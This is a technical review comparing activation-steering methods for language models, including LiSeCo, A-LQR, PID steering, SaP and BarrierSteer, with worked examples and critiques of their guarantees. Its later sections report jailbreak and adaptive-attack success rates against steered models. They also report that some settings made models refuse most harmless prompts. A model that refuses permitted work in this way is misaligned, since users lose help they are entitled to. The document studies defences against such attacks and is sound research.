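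One argument for the smallest correction is that moving an activation to the nearest point in the target language's region should preserve meaning when a model changes language. This relies on the semantic hub hypothesis, according to which a sentence's activation is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. However, the hypothesis only covers the activations of real sentences, and the nearest point on a probe's boundary may not be the activation of any sentence, so the argument needs experimental support.

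For their experiments they adapted XStoryCloze, a benchmark of short stories with two possible last sentences, one plausible and one implausible, in several languages. The model read a story in one language and had to write the last sentence in another. No instruction told it to switch, so the change of language had to come from the corrections. Michaelov and colleagues then put each sentence through three pass-or-fail tests:

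- A language classifier must rate the target language as the most likely one.
- The sentence must be closer in meaning to the plausible ending than to the implausible one, as measured by a model that turns sentences from different languages into comparable vectors.
- The logarithm of its perplexity must be no more than two standard deviations above the average for text the model writes without steering when the story is already in the target language.

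A sentence that passes all three tests has what they call adhered coherence. For the third test they used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, because a neural language model prone to repetition would predict repetitive text easily and give it too good a score. The second test is lenient because a fluent but unrelated sentence would be closer to the plausible ending about half the time by chance. An adhered coherence of 50% could therefore mean that the model writes good Hindi that is unrelated to the story.

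Michaelov and colleagues first explored the settings on Llama 3.2 1B, with stories in English, Spanish and Hindi. They tried each method at a single layer and at all layers from a given one to the last. LiSeCo worked best at all or most of the layers with a very low limit, which supports constraining every layer. Difference in means worked best at one layer in the final third of the network, with a strength of 1. Judging by the formula, the likely reason for the difference is that LiSeCo adds little or nothing where an earlier correction persists, while difference in means adds its fixed vector regardless. Over twenty layers, the total can reach twenty times the intended amount.

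The main test used eight other models and added Chinese, which made twelve language pairs with 1,512 held-out stories each. It compared LiSeCo applied at all layers with difference in means applied at the best single layer.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| LiSeCo better | BLOOM 7.1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Tiny Aya Base |
| No clear difference | Qwen 3 8B |
| Difference in means better | EuroLLM 9B, Gemma 3 1B |

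LiSeCo also needed less tuning. Michaelov and colleagues chose the layer for difference in means separately for each model. For LiSeCo, they tried both a separate limit for each model and a single limit of 10⁻⁸ for all models, and it did better on the same five models either way. An engineer who has a new model and no time for tuning should therefore start with LiSeCo.

The comparison is not quite even, because Michaelov and colleagues kept the strength of difference in means at 1 for all eight models, a value they had found on one small Llama model. Some of the larger models might have done better with another strength. LiSeCo might also have done better with a lower limit than any they tested. The lowest limits did best in the exploratory tests, so they extended the range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ then did best for six of the eight models. A limit of 10⁻⁸ means a target score of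 −18.4, and 997 sentences are too few to check a predicted probability of one in a hundred million. With a limit this low, the operator is in effect choosing a strength, although one that works across many models.

### Where LiSeCo did worse

On EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked for only four of the twelve language pairs: the three with English as the target, and English to Spanish. Gemma 3 showed a milder form of the same pattern. When the target was Hindi, difference in means worked better than LiSeCo on Qwen 3, but LiSeCo worked better on the Llama models. If the code applies the formula correctly, the activations satisfied every layer's probe constraint in all these cases, including the eight pairs where LiSeCo failed on EuroLLM.

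Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the probes, which may rely on a feature the model does not use to choose its output language. They also suggest an explanation specific to multilingual models. A probe trained on English and Hindi divides the whole activation space in two, so every other language must fall on one side or the other. A correction that moves an activation just across the boundary from English might therefore land in another language's region. English dominates the training data of most models, so it may occupy a larger or better-defined part of the space, which would explain why every model could switch into English.

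These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them directly. One could test the second by training a probe to separate the target language from all the others combined and checking whether EuroLLM's missing pairs start to work. Michaelov and colleagues point out that LiSeCo accepts any linear classifier, so this test would not change the formula. They see an advantage in the guarantee that the activation reaches the probe's region, because a failure to change the text is then evidence against the probe. This reasoning holds as long as the correction has not damaged the activation in some other way.

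### How the guarantee changed

The claims about LiSeCo have become more modest over time. In May 2024, Cheng and colleagues wrote that their intervention "is guaranteed (in probability) to steer the output into the allowed region". They defined their goal as restricting the sequences a model can generate to an allowed set, so a reader would naturally take the guarantee to cover text. The claim would be true, as judged by the probe, if "output" instead meant the activation after the last layer.

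Their results contradicted that reading. For Llama and Pythia, the share of toxic texts exceeded the limit on the predicted probability, and they concluded that the probes had learned only an approximation of toxicity. They also listed as a limitation that the intervention can be no better than the probes, which can be no better than their training data.

Cheng and colleagues make a more careful claim in their abstract for a NeurIPS workshop later that year. They say their method is guaranteed to "steer trajectories away from regions corresponding to undesired meanings", where a trajectory is the series of activations from layer to layer. The guarantee no longer covers the output, but it still assumes that the probe's unsafe region is the same as the region of undesired meanings.

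In the 2026 version, Cheng and Amo Alonso claim control only over activations and leave the model's behaviour as an open problem. They also changed the title from *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* to *LiSeCo: Linear Semantic Control for Language Generation*. Under a new lemma, control of activations would carry over to the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's prediction equalled the score the finished output would receive.

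The stronger promise still appears in the work of Michaelov and colleagues, who list a "guaranteed language transition" among the requirements for their method. They define it as moving the activations into the target language's region so that, for any text in the source language, a classifier assigns the continuation to the target language. The formula ensures that the activations move into that region. Whether the classifier then assigns the continuation to the target language has to be tested by experiment, and on EuroLLM the transition failed for most of the language pairs.

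## The case for planning the correction across layers

Because LiSeCo corrects each layer separately, its corrections may be larger in total than necessary. Later layers can amplify an earlier correction, shrink it or change its direction, and a method that plans ahead can take advantage of these effects.

### A two-layer example

Suppose each activation is a single number and the probe score is that number. The first activation is 1, and its upper bound is also 1. The next layer triples its input, and the upper bound on its output is 0.

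The first activation already satisfies its bound, so layer-by-layer correction does not change it. The next layer then outputs 3, which needs a correction of −3. The sum of the squared corrections is 9.

Joint planning minimises θ₁² + θ₂² subject to both bounds. The second one requires

3(1 + θ₁) + θ₂ ≤ 0

and the cheapest solution meets it exactly, so θ₂ = −3(1 + θ₁). The cost is then θ₁² + 9(1 + θ₁)². Its derivative, 2θ₁ + 18(1 + θ₁), is zero at θ₁ = −0.9, which gives θ₂ = −0.3. The cost is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, a tenth of the layer-by-layer cost.

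Planning requires a smaller correction because a push of 1 before the layer has the same effect as a push of 3 after it. If the layer multiplied its input by g instead of 3, the total squared size of the pushes would be g² without planning and g²/(1 + g²) with it. Planning halves this total when the layer passes the number on unchanged (g = 1), but reduces it by only a fifth when the layer halves the number (g = 1/2).

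The saving also depends on the loose first bound. If the first activation also had to be at most 0, both approaches would correct it by −1 and make no later correction. LiSeCo normally applies the same probability limit at every controlled layer, so its early corrections already reduce some of the correction needed at later layers. Planning helps more when a layer raises the next probe's score using something the earlier probe did not detect.

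With real activations, planning also affects the direction of the correction. Suppose a layer acts like multiplication by a matrix A. A correction θ before the layer becomes Aθ after it and changes the next probe's score by w₂·(Aθ), which equals (Aᵀw₂)·θ. The smallest early correction that lowers the later score by a given amount therefore points along −Aᵀw₂. LiSeCo instead corrects along the current layer's probe weights, which may point in a different direction.

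### The linear quadratic regulator

Cheng and colleagues gave up on the joint problem because the layers are non-convex and working backwards for every token would be slow. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) avoids both difficulties by approximating each layer with a linear function and working backwards only once, before generation starts. Its method, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), adapts the linear quadratic regulator, which control engineers have used since the 1960s.

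The linear approximation comes from the layer's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the change in each output per unit change in each input. Skifstad and colleagues compute it at the average activation for text with the desired property, such as non-toxic text. If δ is the deviation from a reference path through the layers and u is the added vector, the model is

δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + uₖ

Each layer k has its own matrix Aₖ. Engineers call such a system linear time-varying, with network depth again standing in for time.

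The regulator has no hard constraints. It minimises a sum of penalties, δᵀQδ for deviations and uᵀRu for inputs, where the engineer chooses the matrices Q and R. The best inputs follow from a backward calculation called the Riccati recursion. It starts with S = Q at the last layer and then computes, for each earlier layer,

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ)⁻¹ Sₖ₊₁Aₖ

Sₖ = Qₖ + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ)

The matrix Sₖ gives the cost that a deviation at layer k adds from that layer onwards under the best possible inputs. The gain matrix Kₖ converts a deviation into an input: uₖ = −Kₖδₖ.

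In the two-layer example, let the total penalty be 10 times the square of the final number plus the square of each correction. For the correction after the tripling layer, the recursion gives a gain of 30/11 = 2.73 and S = 8.18, so a deviation of 1 entering that layer leads to a later penalty of 8.18. Because this penalty is large, the gain for the first correction is high, at 8.18/9.18 = 0.89. Starting from a deviation of 1, the first correction is −0.89 and the second is −0.30, close to the joint plan. The final number is 0.03 instead of 0 because a penalty always leaves some remainder.

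*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024) uses a different method to plan ahead. It trains a value function to predict from the current activations how well the text will turn out, then uses gradients to find the best change to those activations. This needs no linear approximation, but it requires training beforehand and optimisation during generation.

### The setpoint and the feedback law

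A-LQR steers towards a setpoint, a target value for one feature of the activation. The feature direction at each layer is the difference in means between, say, non-toxic and toxic prompts. If μ is the length of this difference and v is the vector of length 1 in the same direction, the feature strength of an activation z is v·z, and the setpoint is

β* = λμ

The operator chooses one number λ for all layers, and μ adapts it to each layer's scale. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the shortest change that reaches the setpoint is (β* − v·z)v. This is the minimum-norm correction again, with v as the probe's weights and β* as the target score. A-LQR treats it as the error to reduce and multiplies it by the gain:

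u = (β* − v·z) Kv

K and v are fixed before generation, so A-LQR pushes along one fixed direction per layer, Kv, by an amount that depends on the current activation, much as LiSeCo does. Planning for later layers affects only the direction. Storing the vector Kv for each layer would be enough, but Skifstad and colleagues store the full gain matrices, which take up about 2 GB for Llama-3-8B. In their tests, A-LQR slowed this model from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

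Unlike LiSeCo's threshold, A-LQR's setpoint works in both directions. If an activation is already past the setpoint on the non-toxic side, the error changes sign and A-LQR pushes the activation back.

The setpoint's scale also has an arbitrary zero. Suppose the average feature strength is 10 for toxic prompts and 12 for non-toxic ones. Then μ = 2, and λ = 1 puts the setpoint at 2, which is further from the non-toxic average than toxic prompts are. λ = 1 corresponds to average non-toxic text only if toxic text averages zero along v. Toxicity did fall in the experiments, so this was probably not a serious problem there, but an operator has to tune λ as a strength and can't interpret it as a level of toxicity.

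### The bound on the tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activation can stray from the reference path:

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the layers before k, and Φ is the product of the matrices A − K for the layers in between. The bound includes three sources of error: the initial deviation, the mismatch ε because an average of activations is not a path the model would follow, and the curvature L of each layer. If the matrices A − K shrink deviations fast enough, errors from earlier layers diminish as the activation moves through the network.

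The proof assumes that the layers are smooth, that L limits the curvature near the reference path, and that the controller responds to the whole deviation, u = −Kδ. The last assumption does not hold for A-LQR, whose feedback law responds only to the part of the deviation along v. A − K therefore becomes A − Kvvᵀ, and a deviation perpendicular to v triggers no correction. One could prove a similar bound for the new matrices, but they are less likely to shrink errors in every direction.

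A corollary bounds the error in feature strength, but it requires the reference path to have exactly the target feature strength at every layer. The path is the average for non-toxic prompts, so its feature strength is fixed, while the target changes whenever the operator changes λ.

In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the bound held at every layer. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from the largest values in a sample, so an unusual prompt could exceed that estimate. The bound became looser with adversarial prompts and with Japanese prompts steered towards a path for computer code, although the tracking remained stable.

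### How linear the layers are

If a layer had the same Jacobian everywhere, its linear model would be exact. Skifstad and colleagues therefore computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using activations from different prompts, and compared them in pairs. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the strongest output directions of two Jacobians line up.

For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed the same pattern. Random matrices, used as a baseline, aligned much less. Some structure is clearly shared, but it is weakest in the middle of the network, where concepts have the clearest linear representations in most experiments.

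The score also omits information required for planning. It does not measure the overall size of the Jacobians, so it would not distinguish a layer that triples a deviation from one that passes it on unchanged. It does not measure input directions either, so two layers that produce the same outputs in response to completely different inputs would get a perfect score. However, the best early correction depends on which inputs a later layer responds to. The experiments on generated text are therefore better evidence for the method than the similarity scores.

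### Results, and the missing comparison with LiSeCo

Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity on five sets of 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B and from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B. The best of the other methods reached 0.56% and 0.50% on those two models. On Llama-3.1-70B, A-LQR reduced the share from 5.64% to 1.12%. The paper describes a roughly 30- to 50-fold reduction across models, but the reductions it reports range from 5-fold on the 70B model to 110-fold on the smallest one.

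The text became less predictable, with perplexity rising from 6.7 to 8.4 on Llama-3-8B, from 9.0 to 12.3 on Gemma-2-2B and from 9.0 to 22.4 on Qwen-2.5-3B. A-LQR also made models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83% to 75%.

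None of these experiments includes LiSeCo. Skifstad and colleagues criticise it for reacting at each layer without using the Jacobians and for making large changes that degrade the text, but they do not measure this. Linear AcT is a baseline in both lines of work, but the two teams chose their prompts differently, so it can't be used to compare their results indirectly.

Skifstad and colleagues tested planning by comparing A-LQR with S-PID, a second controller they built that does not plan. S-PID measures the same feature strength and aims for the same setpoint but does not use the Jacobians. In the main toxicity test, A-LQR produced fewer toxic texts than S-PID on seven of eight models and tied on the eighth. On two of the smallest models, S-PID also made the text much less fluent, with perplexities of 192 and 376.

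A separate test used highly toxic prompts and several values of λ. With mild setpoints, S-PID removed more toxicity at the same λ. But the same λ doesn't mean the same strength in practice, so it is fairer to compare settings that left similar amounts of toxicity, as the table does for strong settings. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, so it is low for repetitive text.

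| Model | S-PID: toxic texts | S-PID: variety | A-LQR: toxic texts | A-LQR: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.7% | 0.58 | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7% | 0.54 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0% | 0.63 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.0% | 0.67 | 0.0% | 0.76 |

A-LQR did better on the Llama and Qwen models, and S-PID did better on both Gemma models. Variety is a crude measure, since gibberish can score well on it. Even so, the advantage of planning looks smaller and less consistent here than in the main results, and it appears mostly when the operator steers strongly.

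### PID steering

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham et al., 2026) instead uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which Nicolas Minorsky analysed in 1922 for steering ships. A helmsman who turns the rudder in proportion to the heading error will hold a slightly wrong course in a steady crosswind, because with no error the rudder would be centred and would not oppose the wind. An integral term adds up past errors and keeps turning the rudder until the remaining error disappears. A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshooting.

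In PID steering, the error at layer k is the difference in means r(k) between the desired and undesired training texts. The steering vector is

u(k) = Kₚr(k) + Kᵢ[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where the three K's are ordinary numbers. For example, if the difference along some direction is 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 at three successive layers, gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.05 give a push of 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.005 = 0.545 at the third. In the sequential version, the program applies the earlier steering vectors to the undesired training texts before measuring the next difference, so each vector takes account of what the previous ones achieved.

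All of this feedback uses averages of the training texts. When the model later writes for a user, the program adds the same finished vectors whatever the current activation is, so Skifstad and colleagues call the method effectively open-loop. The method also doesn't account for later layers, since each vector depends only on the current and earlier ones.

Nguyen and colleagues show that several earlier methods, including Activation Addition, amount to proportional control. They model the average error e as

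e(k+1) = A e(k) − A u(k) + w

where A is the average Jacobian and w is a disturbance caused by differences between individual prompts. Take A = 1, w = 0.1 and a proportional gain of 0.5. The error settles at 0.2, where each layer's correction removes 0.1 and the disturbance puts 0.1 back. An integral term can supply the missing 0.1 and let the error fall to zero. In general, it can cancel only the part of the disturbance that an input could have produced by passing through the layer. The idea of a settled error also assumes that A and w approach constant values, while a real model has a few dozen layers that all differ.

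The proof that the integral term keeps the error under control mistakenly replaces each quantity with its size, which discards the minus sign that makes the feedback corrective. The resulting system grows for any positive integral gain, but a sign error in its characteristic polynomial makes it look stable. The stated condition is too weak. With A = −0.5, a proportional gain of 0.5 and an integral gain of 0.1, the condition holds but the error still grows by about 4% per layer.

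This counterexample requires a layer that reverses the error, but Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that errors keep roughly the same direction from layer to layer. The condition does ensure stability if A is a positive constant and the error is a single number. The general claim remains unproved, and so does the theorem for the full PID controller, which depends on it. A further theorem is that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot if there is no disturbance and the derivative gain is small enough.

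In the experiments, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. Mean-AcT, the same sequential method with only the proportional term, reached 0.68% and 1.21%, but the margins of error overlap on both models. When Skifstad and colleagues ran both methods, Mean-AcT did better on Gemma-2-2B (0.50% against 0.86%), and the two were about equal on Llama-3-8B. Neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. The evidence that the integral and derivative terms help is weak.

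### An exact limit or a bounded error

| Method | Correction at a layer | Uses the current activation | Uses later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | (c − s)w/‖w‖², only if s is above c | Yes | No |
| PID steering | u(k), the same for every activation | No | No |
| A-LQR | (β* − v·z)Kv | Yes | Yes |

LiSeCo's defenders can reply that it also uses feedback, since it measures each activation after any earlier corrections have taken effect. It does not predict how a correction will affect later layers, but its guarantee needs no model of the layers.

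The planned corrections in the two-layer example were right only because the layer tripled its input, as expected. Suppose the layer instead multiplies its input by 5 on some prompt. The first correction leaves 0.1, the layer turns this into 0.5, and the planned correction of −0.3 leaves 0.2, which is above the bound of 0. A-LQR can't adjust the second correction in time because it measures the activation before the layer and adds the correction after it. Feedback at a later layer could reduce the error, but A-LQR doesn't guarantee meeting the bound exactly. LiSeCo measures 5 after the layer and subtracts 5, which meets the bound with a correction whose squared size is 25.

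The two approaches can be combined. A program could make the planned correction of −0.9 first, then measure 0.5 and subtract that. The squared corrections would sum to 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, and the bound would hold. More generally, a planner could choose the early corrections, with LiSeCo's formula as a final check at every layer. The guarantee would then hold despite any error in the linear model, and such errors would only make the corrections larger.

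It is less clear whether the shorter corrections would improve the text, because the sum of squared lengths is only a proxy for text quality. In the original two-layer example, both approaches end with a second activation of 0. Every later layer then receives the same number for this token, so the tenfold reduction in the sum makes no difference to the next word. The plan also changes the first activation by 90%, while LiSeCo leaves it alone, and that activation can affect later tokens through attention. If each length were measured relative to the size of its activation, the plan would have the larger sum, at 0.9² + 1² = 1.81 against 1 for LiSeCo.

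When activations have thousands of entries, the two approaches would usually end at different activations, and the planned one might well be closer to what the model would have produced on its own. Testing this would require running LiSeCo with and without planning, using the same probes and thresholds, and comparing both the text and the lengths of the corrections. Even a perfect plan would still rely on the probes' flat boundaries.

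## The case for curved or multiple boundaries

A flat boundary suits a property that varies along a single direction. But safety usually involves many properties, such as violence, fraud and leaks of private information, and a single probe has to cover them all.

Suppose there are 14 kinds of harm, and each moves an activation a distance r away from ordinary text, in a direction at right angles to the other 13. One flat boundary can still separate all of them from ordinary text if the probe's weight vector is the sum of the 14 directions. But along that vector, each kind of harm is only r/√14, or about 0.27r, away from ordinary text, which leaves little room for error. A correction that brings an activation for violent text down to the score of ordinary text also removes only a fourteenth of the violence component, and it subtracts the same amount along each of the other 13 directions, even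 though the text contains none of those harms. A correction using a separate probe for violence would remove the whole violence component.

A curved boundary can enclose a region, whereas a half-space is unbounded and so includes activations unlike any the model produces on real text. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports geometric distortions in activation space and therefore moves activations along curved paths. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) cites an experiment in which non-linear probes read the Othello board more accurately than linear ones. But linear probes were almost always right once the property was defined as "my" discs versus "yours", so a curved boundary sometimes only makes up for a badly chosen property.

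### One step towards a curved boundary

Let b(x) be a function, not an intercept, that is at least 0 for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. For a flat boundary, b(x) is the target score minus the probe score. The gradient ∇b(x) points in the direction where b rises fastest, and for a curved boundary it varies between activations. *WAQS* (2026), for example, uses a quadratic probe with the score x·Wx + w·x plus a constant. If the matrix W is symmetric, the score's gradient is 2Wx + w, so the steering direction depends on the activation.

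Near x, a flat function approximates b:

b(x + θ) ≈ b(x) + ∇b(x)·θ

Setting the right-hand side to zero leads back to the half-space problem, and the shortest solution is

θ = −b(x) ∇b(x) / ‖∇b(x)‖²

This is LiSeCo's formula if the boundary is flat. If it is curved, the corrected activation may still be unsafe.

Suppose the safe region is a disc of radius 1, with b(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², and the activation starts at x = (2, 0). There b is −3 and the gradient is (−4, 0), so the correction is (−0.75, 0). This moves the activation to (1.25, 0), which is still outside the disc. The nearest safe point is (1, 0). The step falls short because b is concave and so lies below its linear approximation.

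If the disc is the unsafe region instead, the step is too long. From (0.5, 0) it goes to (1.25, 0), although (1, 0) would be enough. At the centre of the disc, the gradient is zero and the formula gives no correction.

Repeating the step helps. In the first example, two more steps take the activation to 1.025 and then 1.0003, and aiming slightly inside the disc would get it across the boundary. But each step needs a new gradient, and if the boundary is complicated, the steps may not reach the nearest safe point, or any safe point.

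### Several flat boundaries

Using several flat boundaries avoids the problem of curvature, but correcting for one can violate another. Suppose one probe measures hostility with weights (1, 0), another measures flattery with weights (−1, 1), and both scores must be at most 0. The activation (1, 0.5) has a hostility score of 1, which is too high, and an acceptable flattery score of −0.5. Correcting the hostility moves it to (0, 0.5), which raises the flattery score to 0.5. Correcting the flattery then moves it to (0.25, 0.25), which is too hostile again. Each further round halves the violation without removing it. *Quadrotor Stabilization with Safety Guarantees* (2024) describes the same difficulty with drones, where repeatedly applying a formula for one constraint no longer ensures safety because each application changes the result of the last.

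The nearest activation that satisfies both probes is (0, 0), and there is a formula for reaching it. If the rows of a matrix W are the probes' weights, the shortest correction that puts every score exactly on target is

θ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(c − s)

where c and s now list the target and current scores. Here it gives (−1, −0.5). The difficulty is deciding which probes to include. From (1, −2), correcting the hostility alone would be enough, and including the flattery probe would needlessly raise its score to 0. With 30 probes there are about a billion possible combinations, so a program has to search for the right one, usually with a quadratic programming solver. The search always has an answer if none of the weight vectors is a combination of the others.

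### SaP

Chen, As and Krause (2025) use several boundaries in their SaP (Safety Polytope) method, described in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. An activation is safe if φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every boundary k, in the notation of *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP. SaP computes z by multiplying the activation by a matrix and setting negative results to zero, which gives 16,384 features. The boundaries, or facets, are flat in this feature space but can bend in the original activation space.

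SaP has no closed-form correction. It searches for a nearby safe activation by taking 100 gradient steps on a sum of penalties for distance and violations, so the search can stop before it reaches the safe region.

Increasing the number of facets from one to 40 raised Ministral-8B's average accuracy at recognising harmful text in 14 categories from 76.8% to 82.5%. The encoder mattered even more for this model's resistance to adversarial prompts written to elicit harmful answers. The average attack success rate was 51.5% with facets on the raw activations and 1.7% with the encoder. On Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues also observed that SaP can make Ministral-8B's answers incoherent under many attacks. Since an incoherent answer is useless to an attacker, some of the improvement may come from damage to the text.

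### How BarrierSteer works

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces SaP's facets with neural networks and its gradient steps with a formula. It treats each network as a control barrier function, a tool engineers use to keep robots and other machines within safe limits. Such a function b is positive inside the safe region, and the controller must keep b's rate of change at or above −αb, where α is a positive constant. This means b may fall quickly well inside the region, but it must not fall at the boundary and must rise outside it.

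To train the barriers, Tran and colleagues had a classifier label each of the model's responses as safe or unsafe and gave every token's activation the label of the whole response. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. The loss is

Σ_safe Σₖ [−bₖ(x)]₊ + λ Σ_unsafe [minₖ bₖ(x) + ε]₊

where [·]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. The first part penalises every barrier that is negative for a safe activation. The second penalises an unsafe activation unless at least one barrier is at or below −ε, and λ sets how much this part counts. By default there are four barriers, each a five-layer network that reads activations at layer 20.

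BarrierSteer's steps run from token to token, whereas LiSeCo's run from layer to layer. Let xₜ be the activation for token t at layer 20. If any barrier is negative there, the program chooses the movement u that minimises

‖u − (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)‖²

subject to ∇bₖ(xₜ)·u + αbₖ(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every barrier k, and replaces xₜ with xₜ₋₁ + u. The constant α now acts as the steering strength.

Solving this with many barriers is slow, so the default version first merges them into one:

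B(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ e^(−κbₖ(x))

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) uses the same kind of expression in control engineering. B is a smooth version of the minimum. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) gives a bound for K barriers: B is below the true minimum by at most ln(K)/κ. If B is at least 0, every barrier is also at least 0. The merged safe region is slightly smaller than the original, or much smaller if κ is low. In a robot navigation example in *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026), a low κ led to an inaccurate assessment of whether the robot's position was safe.

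Merging does not remove the conflict between hostility and flattery. The merged boundary is curved even though both original boundaries are flat, so a single step can miss it. With κ = 10, a first-order step on the merged barrier takes (1, 0.5) almost exactly to (0, 0.5), where the flattery score is again too high.

### Whether an unsafe activation ends up safe

Tran and colleagues state a theorem that the update keeps a safe activation safe and shrinks the violation of an unsafe one exponentially. The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that a simple local model describes how activations change between tokens. They say this guarantee is useful for the text only if the barriers capture the intended idea of safety.

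A single flat barrier makes it easy to see what the program does. Write u as (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + θ, so that θ is the correction to xₜ. For a flat barrier, the constraint is then equivalent to

b(xₜ + θ) ≥ b(xₜ₋₁) − αb(xₜ)

LiSeCo would require b(xₜ + θ) ≥ 0. Suppose α = 1 and the barrier's value is −1 for the previous token and −0.5 for the current one. The right-hand side of the program's constraint is then −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The current activation already meets this constraint, so the program makes no correction and the activation stays unsafe.

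The algorithm in the appendix does the same, because it starts the movement at xₜ₋₁ but evaluates the barrier and its gradient at xₜ. If it used the same activation for both, a strength of 1 would bring a flat barrier to at least 0. The example also conflicts with the theorem's exponential progress. At a strength of 1, the violation should shrink to at most 37% of its starting value, but it ends at 0.5 whether it started at 1 or 0.5. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats both activations as one state. Tran and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that one step may not reach the safe region and that the method has no worst-case guarantee.

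The program can also correct too much. If b falls from 2 to −1 and α is 0.01, the constraint requires b to reach 2.01, so the correction must raise it by 3.01 when 1 would be enough. At low strengths, the program mostly undoes any fall in b since the previous token. This may be why a strength of only 0.001 reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2-1.5B to 0.2%.

The appendix's formula for the solution has a separate error. It takes the positive part of a quantity where it needs the negative part, so as written it would leave a lone violated constraint uncorrected. This is probably a misprint, since the method clearly had an effect in the experiments.

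### BarrierSteer's results

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on responses to 320 harmful requests under nine attack methods and tested them on 80 other requests. They also used a tenth, adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | Nine attacks: SaP | Nine attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Adaptive attack: BarrierSteer |
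|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

SaP did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own tests, where it reduced the rate on Ministral-8B from 56% to 3%. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter test, which uses only harmful requests absent from training.

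BarrierSteer had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The largest drop was 1.7 points, on Ministral-8B. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4 points. But on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. SaP and two fixed-direction methods led to nearly the same drop, so the cause may be something all four methods share.

The text gives the steering strength for these results as 0.01, but the full results show that only the Qwen2 figures come from that setting. The other three models' figures match a strength of 0.1. On Ministral-8B, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time at 0.01, compared with 20% at 0.1. But at 0.1, Qwen2-1.5B refused 60% of harmless prompts. An operator would therefore have to tune the strength for each model.

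BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token on Qwen2-1.5B, and SaP took 191 milliseconds. Cutting SaP's gradient steps from 100 to one only reduced its time to 140 milliseconds, so most of its delay does not depend on the number of steps. Generating a full set of answers took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

Tran and colleagues ran the most direct test of curved boundaries on Qwen2-1.5B, using 14 barriers, one for each category of harm. They compared neural networks with linear probes trained on the same data. Without correction, 22.8% of the responses were harmful.

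| How BarrierSteer combined the barriers | Harmful with flat barriers | Harmful with curved barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Two most violated barriers only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Quadratic program with all 14 | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| One merged barrier | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Curved barriers did better each time, but the merged results are hard to interpret because κ was only 0.01. If all 14 barriers were at 0, the merged value would be −ln(14)/0.01, or −264. Unless the barriers' values are in the hundreds, the merged method corrects the activation as if it were deep in the unsafe region, and the size of the correction may matter more than the shape of the boundary. The quadratic program does not use κ, so its results are better evidence for curvature. But they were also obtained at a strength of 1, which made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts in the attack tests, and the comparison did not measure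 refusals or text quality.

### The reply for flat boundaries

With a single flat boundary, one step always reaches the safe side, as Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed experimentally. The operator knows exactly what the correction achieved, though it may have been the wrong goal. Each check takes one dot product per layer, which is 1,536 multiplications for Qwen2-1.5B. For the same model, BarrierSteer uses four networks with 23.6 million parameters and must also compute their gradients.

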